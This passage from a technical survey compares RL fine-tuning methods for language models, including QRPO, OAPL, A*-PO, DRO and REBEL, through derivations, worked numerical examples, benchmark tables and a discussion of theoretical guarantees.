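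(β/√n) √(e^(1/β²) − 1)

Since e^(1/β²) is e¹⁰⁰ here, Matrenok and colleagues put the requirement at roughly 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt.

That figure depends on a long upper tail, which star ratings don't have. If the reference model earns five stars on 10% of its answers to a prompt, then at β = 0.1 those answers account for nearly all of Z, and rating a hundred samples would be enough to estimate β log Z to within about 0.03 stars. The obstacle is the cost of collecting a hundred human ratings per prompt.

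A rank is much easier to estimate than Z. With n reference responses, the standard deviation of its error is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.16 when n = 10.

For example, suppose five reference responses to a prompt score 2.1, 3.0, 3.4, 4.2 and 4.8, and β = 0.1. Z is then 2,203 and the threshold β log Z is 0.77. The table shows what QRPO would do with five possible training responses.

| Score | Rank q | q minus threshold | Target log-ratio | Target probability, relative to the reference |
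|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.57 | −5.7 | 0.003 times |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | −0.17 | −1.7 | 0.18 times |
| 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.35 times |
| 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 10 times |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 10 times |

Only responses in the top 23% become more likely. This share falls to 5% at β = 0.01 and 1% at β = 0.001, so with smaller penalties, training lowers the probability of nearly everything the reference model would write. This is correct for the objective, because the best policy concentrates on the few best responses.

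QRPO also constrains the overall level of probability, which pairwise losses do not. On a preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely during training and the rejected ones less likely, consistent with the threshold. With β at 0.01 or below, both became less likely.

### What ranks discard

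The last two rows of the table have the same target, although one response barely beats the reference's best response and the other is far better. This reduces both the damage from a reward model giving one answer an absurdly high score and the benefit of a labeller judging one answer "much better".

Ranks also remove differences between prompts. If every reference answer to an easy question is excellent, the least excellent still gets a rank near 0 and training strongly lowers its probability, while the least wrong of several wrong answers to a hard question gets a rank near 1 and becomes more likely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect, but it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a prompt.

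Ratings with few levels cause a further problem. Suppose an answer is either right or wrong and the reference gets a hard question right 10% of the time. A wrong answer scores at least as high as 90% of the reference's answers, so its rank is 0.9, while a right answer has a rank of 1. If the reference gets an easy question right 90% of the time, the ranks are 0.1 and 1. The gap between right and wrong answers is therefore nine times as large on the easy question. Ties also make the formula for Z wrong. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend counting how often each value occurs for each prompt and computing Z from those frequencies, which corrects Z but doesn't change the ranks.

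A trainer can reshape the ranks with any fixed function f and compute Z as the integral of e^(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. The inverse normal cumulative distribution function turns the evenly spread ranks back into a bell curve, and the logarithm gives Z = β/(β + 1). Reshaping can make the gap between the 98th and 99th percentiles larger than the gap between the 50th and 51st, but it cannot recover which prompts had large gaps between scores, because f is the same for every prompt.

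Training on ranks makes β mean the same thing for every reward model. At β = 0.1, it can make a response at most about ten times as likely as under the reference, whether the original scores ran from 0 to 1 or from −33 to 3. The ranks become uninformative once the policy is clearly better than the reference, because nearly every new response then ranks first, so Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference between rounds of training.

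### QRPO on chat and programming

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO is a preference loss that divides log-probabilities by response length and uses no reference model. They gave each method the same search over settings, training 225 models per method, and scored all responses with the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

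| Model and prompts | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | REBEL (%) | QRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every row. Its leads over SimPO are small. Without length control, DPO beat it in both Mistral rows.

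These results are weak evidence about the value of fine-grained scores. For Magpie-Air, QRPO used only one reference response per prompt, so the estimated rank was 1 if the training response scored at least as well and 0 otherwise. For UltraFeedback it used three, which allows four possible ranks. Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy, but hardly mattered when a stronger model had written them, since most of those scored higher than the reference responses anyway.

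The best chat results came with β = 0.0003, where the threshold is 0.998. A top-ranked response then starts with an upward push of 0.002, while a middle-ranked response starts with a downward push of about 0.5. The model learned mostly from responses it was pushed away from, and good responses gained probability only because the model generalised well. Matrenok and colleagues report that training at such low values of β improves the model quickly but later damages it sharply. They advise against this for models that must keep many abilities.

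The programming experiment used LeetCode problems, with the share of test cases passed as the reward. The Llama model passed 20.9% before training, 26.1% after REBEL, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. Results varied by 1.0 to 1.8 points across seeds, so QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is suggestive but not large. Keeping the numerical reward doesn't fully explain that lead, because REBEL also trains on numerical rewards and did worse than DPO, which used only their order.

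The last test compared the length of each answer the trained Llama models gave to the Magpie-Air test prompts with the lengths of the reference model's answers and with the answer's log-ratio, which shows how strongly training had favoured it. DPO and SimPO had favoured longer answers. SimPO's answers were shorter overall, but among them it favoured the longer ones as strongly as DPO did. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting its scores to binary preferences brings the bias back.

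Numerical rewards may have removed the bias toward long answers in one setting but not in another. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model that QRPO trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons without length control and 49.8% with it, which suggests that its answers were long. The win rate of DPO's model rose from 34.3% to 39.4% with length control.

### Estimating Z from logged responses

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, keep DRO's regression but replace the value network with a sum over the dataset. For each prompt, they collect all the rated responses y₁, …, y_k and compute

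Ẑ(x) = Σⱼ π_ref(yⱼ|x) e^(r(x,yⱼ)/β)

Reward Partitioning Optimization then fits each log-ratio to r/β − log Ẑ(x). It needs no critic, reward model or new responses.

The formula is exact if the dataset contains every response that the model could give. Otherwise the sum is too small and the threshold is too low. In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose the dataset has only A and B, with rewards of 1 and 2. Their weights add up to 3.58, instead of 14.5 for all three responses. The targets become 38% for A and 62% for B, which leaves nothing for C, the best response. The same problem occurs with any incomplete dataset, because dividing by Ẑ makes the targets for the logged responses add up to one.

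With one rated response per prompt, the training target does not depend on the rating. The normalizing sum has a single term, π_ref(y|x) e^(r/β), and the response's target probability is that term divided by itself, so it is 1 whether the response got one star or five. With several long responses, the reference probabilities often differ by many orders of magnitude, so the response most likely under the reference model can get a target near 1 whatever its rating. Training on the loss as written is therefore close to imitating the dataset.

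Imitation may also explain the method's strong results. Faye and colleagues trained T5 models of 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose answers mostly come from much more capable models. With a Mistral model as judge, the method beat KTO in 83–94% of comparisons and DRO in 83–85%. With a Llama model as judge, the figures were 61–72% and 65–75%. All methods ran at β = 1, although Richemond and colleagues had found that KTO performed better at β = 5. When Faye and colleagues removed Ẑ and used r/β alone as the target, the full method beat this version in more than 90% of the judges' comparisons. The normalisation may therefore be essential, but imitation would explain the result equally well, because removing Ẑ removes the large upward push on every logged response. Comparing the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers would distinguish the two explanations.

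Faye and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate requires a diverse set of responses for each prompt, including good ones. If the responses came from the reference policy, averaging e^(r/β) over them would give a sounder estimate than summing it, though the average would still have the noise that led Matrenok and colleagues to use ranks.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Extra networks | Extra computation | If the threshold is wrong |
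|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA | Fresh responses with scores | Reward model and critic | Generating text throughout training | Somewhat above-average responses rise when they should fall |
| KTO | One thumb per response | None | Estimating one divergence per batch | The push changes size but not direction |
| DRO | One rating per response, preferably several per prompt | Value network | Training a second model | All targets for the prompt shift, or V absorbs the ratings |
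| QRPO | Any responses, scored on the same scale as reference responses | Reward model or scoring program | Generating and scoring 1–20 reference responses per prompt | Z is exact without ties, but a poor estimate of the rank shifts the target |
| Reward partitioning | Several rated responses per prompt | None | Very little | The policy imitates the logged responses |

Of the methods in the table, only KTO and DRO suit a developer who has nothing but a log of user ratings. QRPO cannot use a human rating alone, because it also needs reference responses scored on the same scale. In practice, that means first training a reward model on the ratings, which makes REINFORCE, RLOO and REBEL available too. DRO makes better use of star ratings. KTO is safer for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because it has no second network to train and no threshold that can cause an update in the wrong direction.

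The experiments do not establish how the four approaches rank. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO because it requires training a second network and has no public implementation, and KTO because an earlier study had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. Faye and colleagues found that KTO and DRO performed about equally, but Richemond and colleagues found otherwise. None of these teams trained directly on ratings from a chatbot's users. They used GPT-4's ratings, a reward model's scores or comparisons split into individual responses, all of which cover their prompts more evenly than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who choose when to give them.

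## Training on responses from older policies

A chatbot's users always rate answers written by an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. Large training runs with automatic scoring use old responses by choice, so that generation and training can run at the same time on separate machines. The policy lag is the number of gradient steps between the version that wrote a response and the version trained on it. A longer lag means fewer interruptions to copy updated parameters to the machines generating responses. It also lets developers reuse one large batch of responses for many updates, or even for several training runs with different settings, as Databricks did for the search model in *KARL* (2026).

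PPO and GRPO need probability ratios to correct for the lag between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained. These ratios become noisier as the two policies diverge. Some developers instead modify the generation software so that its probabilities match the trainer's, but *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) objects that this slows generation and does not remove the lag. The paper uses a regression loss, which needs neither the ratios nor the modified software.

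### Why a regression loss can use old responses

A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. A regression loss instead expresses a condition that the best policy meets for every response separately. If the older policy π_old serves as the reference, that condition is

β log[π*(y|x)/π_old(y|x)] = r(x,y) − V*(x), where V*(x) = β log Z(x)

At the best policy the error is zero for each response, so the average error is zero whichever responses the dataset contains. The source of the data affects how much each error counts, but not which policy minimises the average. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, prove that this minimiser is unique if the behaviour policy can produce every response that the reference policy can. No finite dataset contains all of those responses.

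Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO) replaces V* with the average of r − β log[π/π_ref] over the other responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, its update is the same as REBEL's with a fixed reference. In a small numerical test on responses from the reference policy, AGRO converged to the best policy, while a policy gradient with a KL penalty did not.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics problems, using only responses from the starting model. AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy than the policy gradient with the same β of 0.01. A policy gradient with no penalty crashed after more passes through the data. When about half the responses were fresh and the rest came from earlier in training, the two regularised methods performed about equally well. Tang and colleagues warn that very stale data can still make AGRO unstable.

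### The two parts of the squared loss

Let ℓ be the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)], and let A be the response's reward minus a baseline. Multiplying out the square gives

½(βℓ − A)² = −β[Aℓ − (β/2)ℓ²] + ½A²

The last term does not depend on the policy, and neither does the log π_old inside the first ℓ. Minimising the squared loss is therefore the same as maximising

E_old[A log π(y|x) − (β/2)ℓ²]

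where E_old is an average over the older policy's responses. The first part is an advantage-weighted log-likelihood, which makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The second part penalises the squared change in each response's log-probability. DRO's gradient splits in the same way.

The penalty is not the usual KL penalty, although the two have closely related gradients. Differentiating the divergence gives

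∇KL(π ‖ π_old) = Σ ℓ ∇π + Σ π ∇log π = E_π[ℓ ∇log π]

because the second sum is zero. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio on old samples gives

∇ ½E_old[ℓ²] = E_old[ℓ ∇log π]

The expressions inside the averages are identical, so the gradients match when the current policy generates the responses. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out an oddity in this result: half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, yet its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the divergence's gradient. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) extends the result to other losses on the difference between the policy's log-probability and the target's. Each such loss has the same gradient as some divergence when the current policy generates the samples, and it keeps the same minimum on older samples if they cover the target.

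The two penalties discourage different changes when the responses come from an older policy. Suppose a response's probability rises from 0.1% under the old policy to 50% under the new one. This adds 3.1 to the KL divergence but only 0.02 to the average of ½ℓ², because the old policy rarely produces that response. A response that falls from 50% to 0.1% adds almost nothing to the divergence but 9.7 to the squared penalty. On old data, then, the squared penalty mostly keeps common responses from becoming rare, and does little to limit how common a rare response can become.

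### Baselines that change the result

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only in on-policy training. With old responses, adding a constant c to every advantage for a prompt adds c · E_old[log π(y|x)] to the objective, and

c · E_old[log π(y|x)] = −c · KL(π_old ‖ π) + a constant

A positive c therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and a negative c rewards moving away. The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, so it weights each response by its probability under the old policy. Its gradient is zero while the two policies are equal, so the choice of baseline affects only the steps after the first on a batch.

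With a fixed baseline, the squared loss leads to the exact KL-regularised solution only if the baseline equals V*. AGRO and DRO avoid this problem because their baselines include the average log-ratio and change with the policy.

The best-known fixed baseline is the mean reward of the group. The Chinese company Moonshot used it in 2025 to train its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 and later Kimi K2. As Fawkes and Hartford describe it, the loss for K responses is

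(1/K) Σᵢ [β log(π(yᵢ|x)/π_old(yᵢ|x)) − (rᵢ − r̄)]²

where r̄ is the mean reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies this as the APA loss. Huang and colleagues group squared losses of this kind under the name "Kimi-style".

Fawkes and Hartford explain that the mean reward is the correct baseline when π equals π_old, and approximately correct when the data are only slightly old or β is small. The claim about small β holds only if the policy has not moved far from π_old. At the best policy, the gap between V* and the mean reward grows as β shrinks, and in the three-response example it is 1.94 at β = 0.1.

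### Estimating the optimal value: A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate V* by sampling instead of replacing it with the mean. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages. The trainer first draws eight responses to every training prompt from the reference policy and computes

V̂(x) = β₁ log[(1/G) Σᵢ e^(rᵢ/β₁)]

with G = 8. Then the current policy writes one new response per prompt, and the trainer minimises (β₂ log[π/π_ref] − (r − V̂))², with the reference fixed throughout.

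An estimate of V* from eight samples would be far too inaccurate for rewards with a long upper tail, as Matrenok and colleagues showed. Brantley and colleagues instead reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so V* depends only on how often the reference model is right. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, stopped improving at about eight samples per prompt. Removing the prompts on which all eight samples were wrong shortened training by 28% and slightly raised accuracy.

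A*-PO trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics in 11 hours, compared with about 20 for PPO and GRPO and 15 for REBEL. It scored 76.2% on MATH500, and the others scored between 73.2% and 74.6%. With 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, the methods were about equally accurate, and A*-PO was still faster. But its second stage trains on fresh responses, so these results provide little evidence about training on stale data.

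### How OAPL works

Ritter and colleagues adapted the method to old responses. Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL) repeats five steps:

1. Copy the trained model's parameters to the generating machines. This copy is π_old.
2. Generate a group of responses to each prompt with π_old and score them.
3. Compute V̂ for each prompt from its group.
4. Train the policy to minimise Σᵢ (β₂ log[π(yᵢ|x)/π_old(yᵢ|x)] − (rᵢ − V̂(x)))².
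5. After L gradient steps, discard the stored responses and return to step 1.

The probabilities for π_old come from the generation software, so any mismatch with the training software counts as part of the policy change that the loss penalises. There is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

The same calculation works for graded feedback. For four answers with predicted ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 4 stars and β₁ = 1, V̂ is 3.50 and the advantages are −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. RLOO gave the three-star answer an advantage of zero, but OAPL makes it less likely. V̂ approaches the mean rating of 3 as β₁ grows and the best rating of 4 as β₁ shrinks.

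In theory β₁ and β₂ are the same number, but Ritter and colleagues set β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001 in their experiments. If one answer in four is correct, V̂ is then 0.36 and a correct answer's advantage is 0.64, so its target log-ratio is 643. No policy can reach that target for all correct answers, because their total probability can rise at most from 25% to 100%. As in REBEL's first round on Llama 3, the target only sets the direction of training.

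### OAPL on mathematics and programming

Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Every 50 steps, they updated the copy of the model that generated responses. Their GRPO baseline used importance ratios and responses at most one step old. OAPL had higher accuracy on all three sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. Its responses also stayed varied, while GRPO's became much more uniform. Training remained stable in a further run with a lag of 100 steps.

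The comparison slightly favours OAPL, because the team tried four combinations of β₁ and β₂ and describes no similar search for GRPO. Both methods also capped the overall size of each gradient, which gave OAPL some protection against large steps. This common safeguard is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios.

The programming experiment used much older data. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter model, the team generated eight responses to each prompt, dropped the prompts with no correct response, and trained on the rest for about 400 steps without generating new responses. They then used the new model to generate responses to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO.

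OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or about 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter responses each count as half. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four saved models on the same benchmark they used to report results, which slightly favors OAPL. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured.

### OAPL in KARL

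Databricks used OAPL to train KARL, a model that answers questions by searching collections of documents. They started from GLM 4.5 Air, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. Such models are hard to train with GRPO without extra corrections, but *KARL* reports that training with OAPL was stable without them.

A response here is a long series of searches, search results and reasoning. The loss counts only the tokens the model wrote. When a response grows too long, the model summarises its progress. The trainer then splits the response at each summary and gives every part the reward for the whole response.

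The team trained on two tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to find a single obscure fact, and each answer is right or wrong. In TREC-Biogen, the model writes a report on biomedical research, and an automatic grader measures what share of the required points the report contains. This share is the reward closest to graded feedback in these OAPL experiments. The first round used about 60,000 responses to 7,488 prompts, and the second used about 100,000 responses from the improved model to 12,707 prompts.

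| Score | GLM 4.5 Air | KARL, two rounds | Trained on TREC-Biogen only, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 58.5 | 42.2 |
| TREC-Biogen | 66.0 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Average of four other search tasks | 51.2 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Average of all six tasks | 52.6 | 58.9 | 56.8 |

The gains on the two training tasks are large for so few rounds. However, Databricks reports no GRPO or REBEL run on the same data, so the results do not show how OAPL compares with other algorithms. Much of the improvement may also come from the training questions, which the model helped generate.

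All the rewards in the A*-PO, OAPL and KARL experiments came from answer checkers or automatic graders, not from people. A reward model trained on human ratings may be less reliable than an answer checker once a policy has drifted for 400 steps.

### The policy that a fixed baseline leads to

OAPL's theory uses one β, but its experiments used two values, one a thousand times the other. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference helps by working out which policy minimises the squared loss for any fixed baseline.

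Let ρ be the ratio π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), so that ℓ = log ρ. For one prompt, the objective is to maximise

Σ π_old(y|x) [A log ρ − (β/2)(log ρ)²]

subject to Σ π_old(y|x) ρ = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier βτ for the constraint, gives (A − β log ρ)/ρ = βτ, or

log ρ + τρ = A/β

Without the term τρ, each log-ratio would equal its target, A/β. The multiplier τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution uses the Lambert W function, where W(z) is the number w that satisfies weʷ = z:

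ρ = W(τe^(A/β))/τ

The baseline determines the sign of τ through the sum S = Σ π_old(y|x) e^(A/β), the total probability that the policy would need to meet every target:

- If S is above 1, τ is positive. The policy falls short of its targets, and by most for the responses whose probability rises most, so it is more cautious than the KL-regularised solution.
- If S is exactly 1, τ is zero and the policy is the KL-regularised solution.
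- If S is below 1, τ is negative wherever a solution exists. The policy overshoots its targets, and small errors in the advantages can change it a great deal.

In the three-response example, the old policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and β = 1. With the mean reward of 1.9 as the baseline, the advantages are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. The target probabilities are 0.20, 0.33 and 1.63. The policy cannot match them because they add up to 2.17 instead of 1. Solving the equation gives τ = 0.36 and probabilities of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.58. The table compares the mean reward with three other baselines.

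| Baseline | τ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mean minus β) | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 2.55 |
| 1.9 (mean) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.97 |
| 2.67 (V*, the exact KL solution) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 3.41 |
| 3.0 (too high) | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 3.57 |

For graded feedback, the mean baseline shrinks large gains the most. In the exact solution, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 1 and those of B and C by 2, which match the differences in reward. With the mean baseline, they differ by 0.83 and 1.25, so the step from a good answer to an excellent one counts for less than it should given the rewards.

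Sakhi and colleagues show that OAPL with a single β tends to be aggressive. Within each group, V̂ makes the average of e^(A/β) exactly 1. But the same response can appear in many groups with different estimates of V*, and training depends on its average advantage. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so S is at most 1 and τ is at most zero. Raising β₁ moves V̂ towards the mean reward, which lowers the baseline and makes τ positive. On this account, the published experiments worked because they used settings whose target policy is more cautious than the one in the theory.

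### The β-shifted baseline

Sakhi and colleagues propose setting the caution directly with the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ + β

The extra β adds a penalty of β · KL(π_old ‖ π), by the identity for constant shifts. They prove that the extra β also guarantees τ ≥ 1. If τ were 1, the total probability would be the average of W(e^(A/β)) over the old policy's responses. W(eᵘ) is convex in u, so its average is at least its value at the average u. The average of A/β is 1 and W(e) = 1, so the total would be at least 1. The total falls as τ rises, so the τ that makes the total exactly 1 must be at least 1.

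This caution matters most for extreme advantages. For a response with A/β = 10, the exponential formula multiplies the probability by about 22,000, while with τ = 1 the factor is 7.9, so a few lucky samples from an old policy cannot dominate the result. The policy also improves more slowly, as the first row of the table shows, but each refresh of π_old lets it continue from where it stopped. On a fixed dataset, π_old is never refreshed, so the policy does not recover the lost progress.

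Sakhi and colleagues tested the shift on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems, using four responses per prompt and rewarding correct answers. At a lag of 32 steps, training with the shifted baseline was stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while single-β OAPL became unstable at small β, with falling rewards and increasingly uniform responses. At lags of up to 256 steps, the shifted version reached higher accuracy than OAPL, whose responses either lost their variety or became erratic. The team presents these results as training curves, without final scores.

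These experiments are clearer evidence for a lower baseline than for the shift itself. The table shows the advantages under three baselines when one answer in four is correct and β = 0.001.

| Baseline | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAPL, β₁ = β₂ = 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.749 |
| OAPL as published, β₁ = 1 | 0.643 | −0.357 | −0.107 |
| Mean reward, shifted by β | 0.751 | −0.249 | 0.001 |

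With a single β, OAPL barely reinforces correct answers and strongly penalizes wrong ones. Its average advantage of −0.749 also rewards the policy for moving away from its old responses, and a squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 does little to limit that movement. This alone could explain the collapse. The shift adds only 0.001 to each advantage here, so the mean-reward baseline that Kimi k1.5 used would probably have done almost as well, but Sakhi and colleagues did not test it. They also did not test OAPL with its published settings, which Ritter and colleagues found stable at a lag of 100 steps.

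## What the theorems guarantee and what they assume

Sakhi and colleagues derived the policy that minimises a squared loss with a fixed baseline. Other theorems address when a loss leads to the best policy, and how much an imperfect fit or a limited dataset can reduce the reward. In these results, J(π) is the average reward of policy π's responses.

### A unique minimum for DRO

DRO trains a policy π and a threshold V(x) together by minimising the average square of r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Richemond and colleagues prove that the KL-regularised optimum π*, paired with V* = β log Z(x), is the only minimiser if the data source and the reference policy can produce exactly the same set of responses.

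The loss has only one minimiser, π*. The loss is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the formula for π* makes it zero. Any other minimiser must therefore also make it zero, which means that π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^((r(x,y) − V(x))/β) for every response the data source can produce. These are all the responses the reference can produce, so their probabilities under π must add up to one. Only V = β log Z(x) satisfies this, and it makes π equal to π*.

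The earlier three-response example shows why the condition matters. The reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and β = 1. Suppose the data contain only A and B, so C's reward does not affect the loss. Any V above 1.27 allows a loss of zero, because the policy can match the targets for A and B exactly and give C the remaining probability. C gets 3% at V = 1.3, the correct 75% at V = 2.67, and 93% at V = 4.

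A language model gives every token some probability, so data sampled from one satisfy the condition in principle, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. But no finite dataset contains every possible response.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong threshold. Hold V fixed, minimise the loss over the policy alone, and call the result π_V. Let D(x) be the average of r − β log[π_V/π_ref] over the data for a prompt, minus V(x). Then every response satisfies

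|log[π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x)]| ≤ (2/β) max |D(x) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where μ is the behaviour policy and the maximum runs over responses. If the threshold nearly fits the policy it produces, that policy is close to the best one. In the example, with data from the reference and V fixed at the mean reward of 1.9, D is 0.36 and the bound is 1.36. No probability can then be wrong by more than a factor of 3.9. The largest actual error is a factor of 1.9, for response A.

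The bound depends on π_V, so a trainer can evaluate it only after training. The bound also assumes that training has found the exact minimum for that V. It implies that using one threshold for all prompts would do no harm if every prompt had the same V*.

### REBEL's regret bound

A theorem about the exact minimum doesn't cover a policy that fits the rewards imperfectly. Gao and colleagues prove one for REBEL that does. In each round, one response of every pair comes from the current policy π_t and the other from a base distribution μ. Suppose the regression's average squared error on new pairs from these sources is at most ε in every round. Choose any policy π′ as a standard of comparison. After T rounds with a suitable β, at least one of the trained policies, π̂, satisfies

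J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ O(√(1/T) + √(Cε)), where C = max π′(y|x)/μ(y|x)

The shortfall against π′, called the regret, therefore shrinks with more rounds and a better fit. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of any response's probability under π′ to its probability under μ. If μ is the reference in the three-response example and π′ always gives response C, which has probability 0.2 under μ, the coefficient is 1/0.2 = 5.

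The error ε is an in-distribution error, the kind that supervised learning normally controls. It measures the fit on new pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, so it can be small even if the fit is very poor on responses that rarely appear.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let f_t = β log[π_(t+1)/π_t], the reward implied by the change in the policy. The regression makes differences in f_t match differences in r. Apart from a constant for each prompt, f_t then has a mean squared error of at most ε under both π_t and μ.
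2. By definition, π_(t+1) is proportional to π_t e^(f_t/β). Each round is therefore an exact mirror descent update for a slightly wrong reward.
3. Whenever π′ has an advantage over π_t under that reward, the update reduces KL(π′ ‖ π_t). A divergence cannot fall below zero, which limits the total advantage over all rounds. With the best β, the average advantage is at most 2A√(KL(π′ ‖ π₀)/T), where A bounds the size of the implied advantages.
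4. Replacing the implied reward by the true one adds at most √(10Cε), because π′ can encounter any error at most C times as often as μ does.

Gao and colleagues start from a policy that gives every response equal probability, so the divergence in step 3 is at most the logarithm of the number of responses. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000, this bound is about 1,176. The same argument works when starting from a supervised model, and the divergence is smaller if π′ is reasonably close to that model.

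The proof bounds the average shortfall over all T policies, so at least one policy must be as good as the average, but the last one may not be. Suppose a nonsense response has a probability of one in a million, all responses have the same reward, and β = 1. If the regression overestimates the nonsense response's reward by 20, the average squared error over pairs is only 0.0008, but the update multiplies that response's weight by e²⁰, and the new policy gives it 99.8% of the time. In the next round, the nonsense response appears in nearly every pair, so ε can be small only if the regression fits that response well. A trainer who stops before that round would keep the bad policy, unless they evaluate several saved policies and choose the best.

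The constants make the guarantee weak in practice. If A is 1 and KL(π′ ‖ π₀) is 30, about the size of the divergences in the summarisation experiments, the first term falls below 0.1 only after 12,000 rounds. Gao and colleagues' summarisation runs had roughly 230 rounds, which gives a bound of 0.72 before adding any regression error. The proof also requires β to be at least A, but the first chat round used a β of one millionth. Finally, A must bound the implied advantage of every possible response, including those that never appear in training, and a small average error does not ensure this.

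### Improvement in every round

When the regression has no error on any possible pair, each new policy maximises J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_t). Keeping the old policy would score J(π_t), so the new one must score at least as much:

J(π_(t+1)) ≥ J(π_t) + β KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

In the three-response example, the first exact round raises the average reward by 1.51, about twice the minimum of 0.74 that the inequality requires.

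Exact updates also give a guarantee for the last policy, since no earlier policy can have a higher average reward. Its average reward falls short of that of π′ by at most β KL(π′ ‖ π₀)/T, a bound that shrinks faster than √(1/T) as T grows. Gao and colleagues call the assumption of exact updates extremely strong, because supervised learning cannot ensure a perfect fit on every response. A small error in the fit can be enough to lose the guarantee, as the example of the nonsense response shows.

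### Offline data and the chi-squared penalty

With a fixed dataset, no later round can expose such a mistake. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study this case for n comparisons between responses from the reference policy. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward between 0 and R_max. Their coverage coefficient is an average instead of a maximum:

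C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

For the best policy in the three-response example it is 2.9, while the maximum ratio is 3.8.

Guarantees differ in which policies the data must cover. Some require only single-policy coverage, which means the data cover the policy used for comparison. Weaker guarantees require all-policy coverage, which means the data cover every policy the network could become, including those that write nonsense. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, DPO generally has only the weaker kind.

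Their counterexample shows why the KL penalty is not enough. It uses n = 1,000 and four possible responses. The reference policy gives a standard answer half the time and a poor one almost all the rest of the time. An excellent answer and a faulty one each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. The chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about 14%. The reward model is limited to two candidates, the true rewards and a version that swaps the rewards of the two rare answers. When neither rare answer appears, both candidates fit the data equally well, so training may select the wrong one. The table shows the best policies for that wrong reward at β = 0.05.

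| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | With KL penalty | With chi-squared and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
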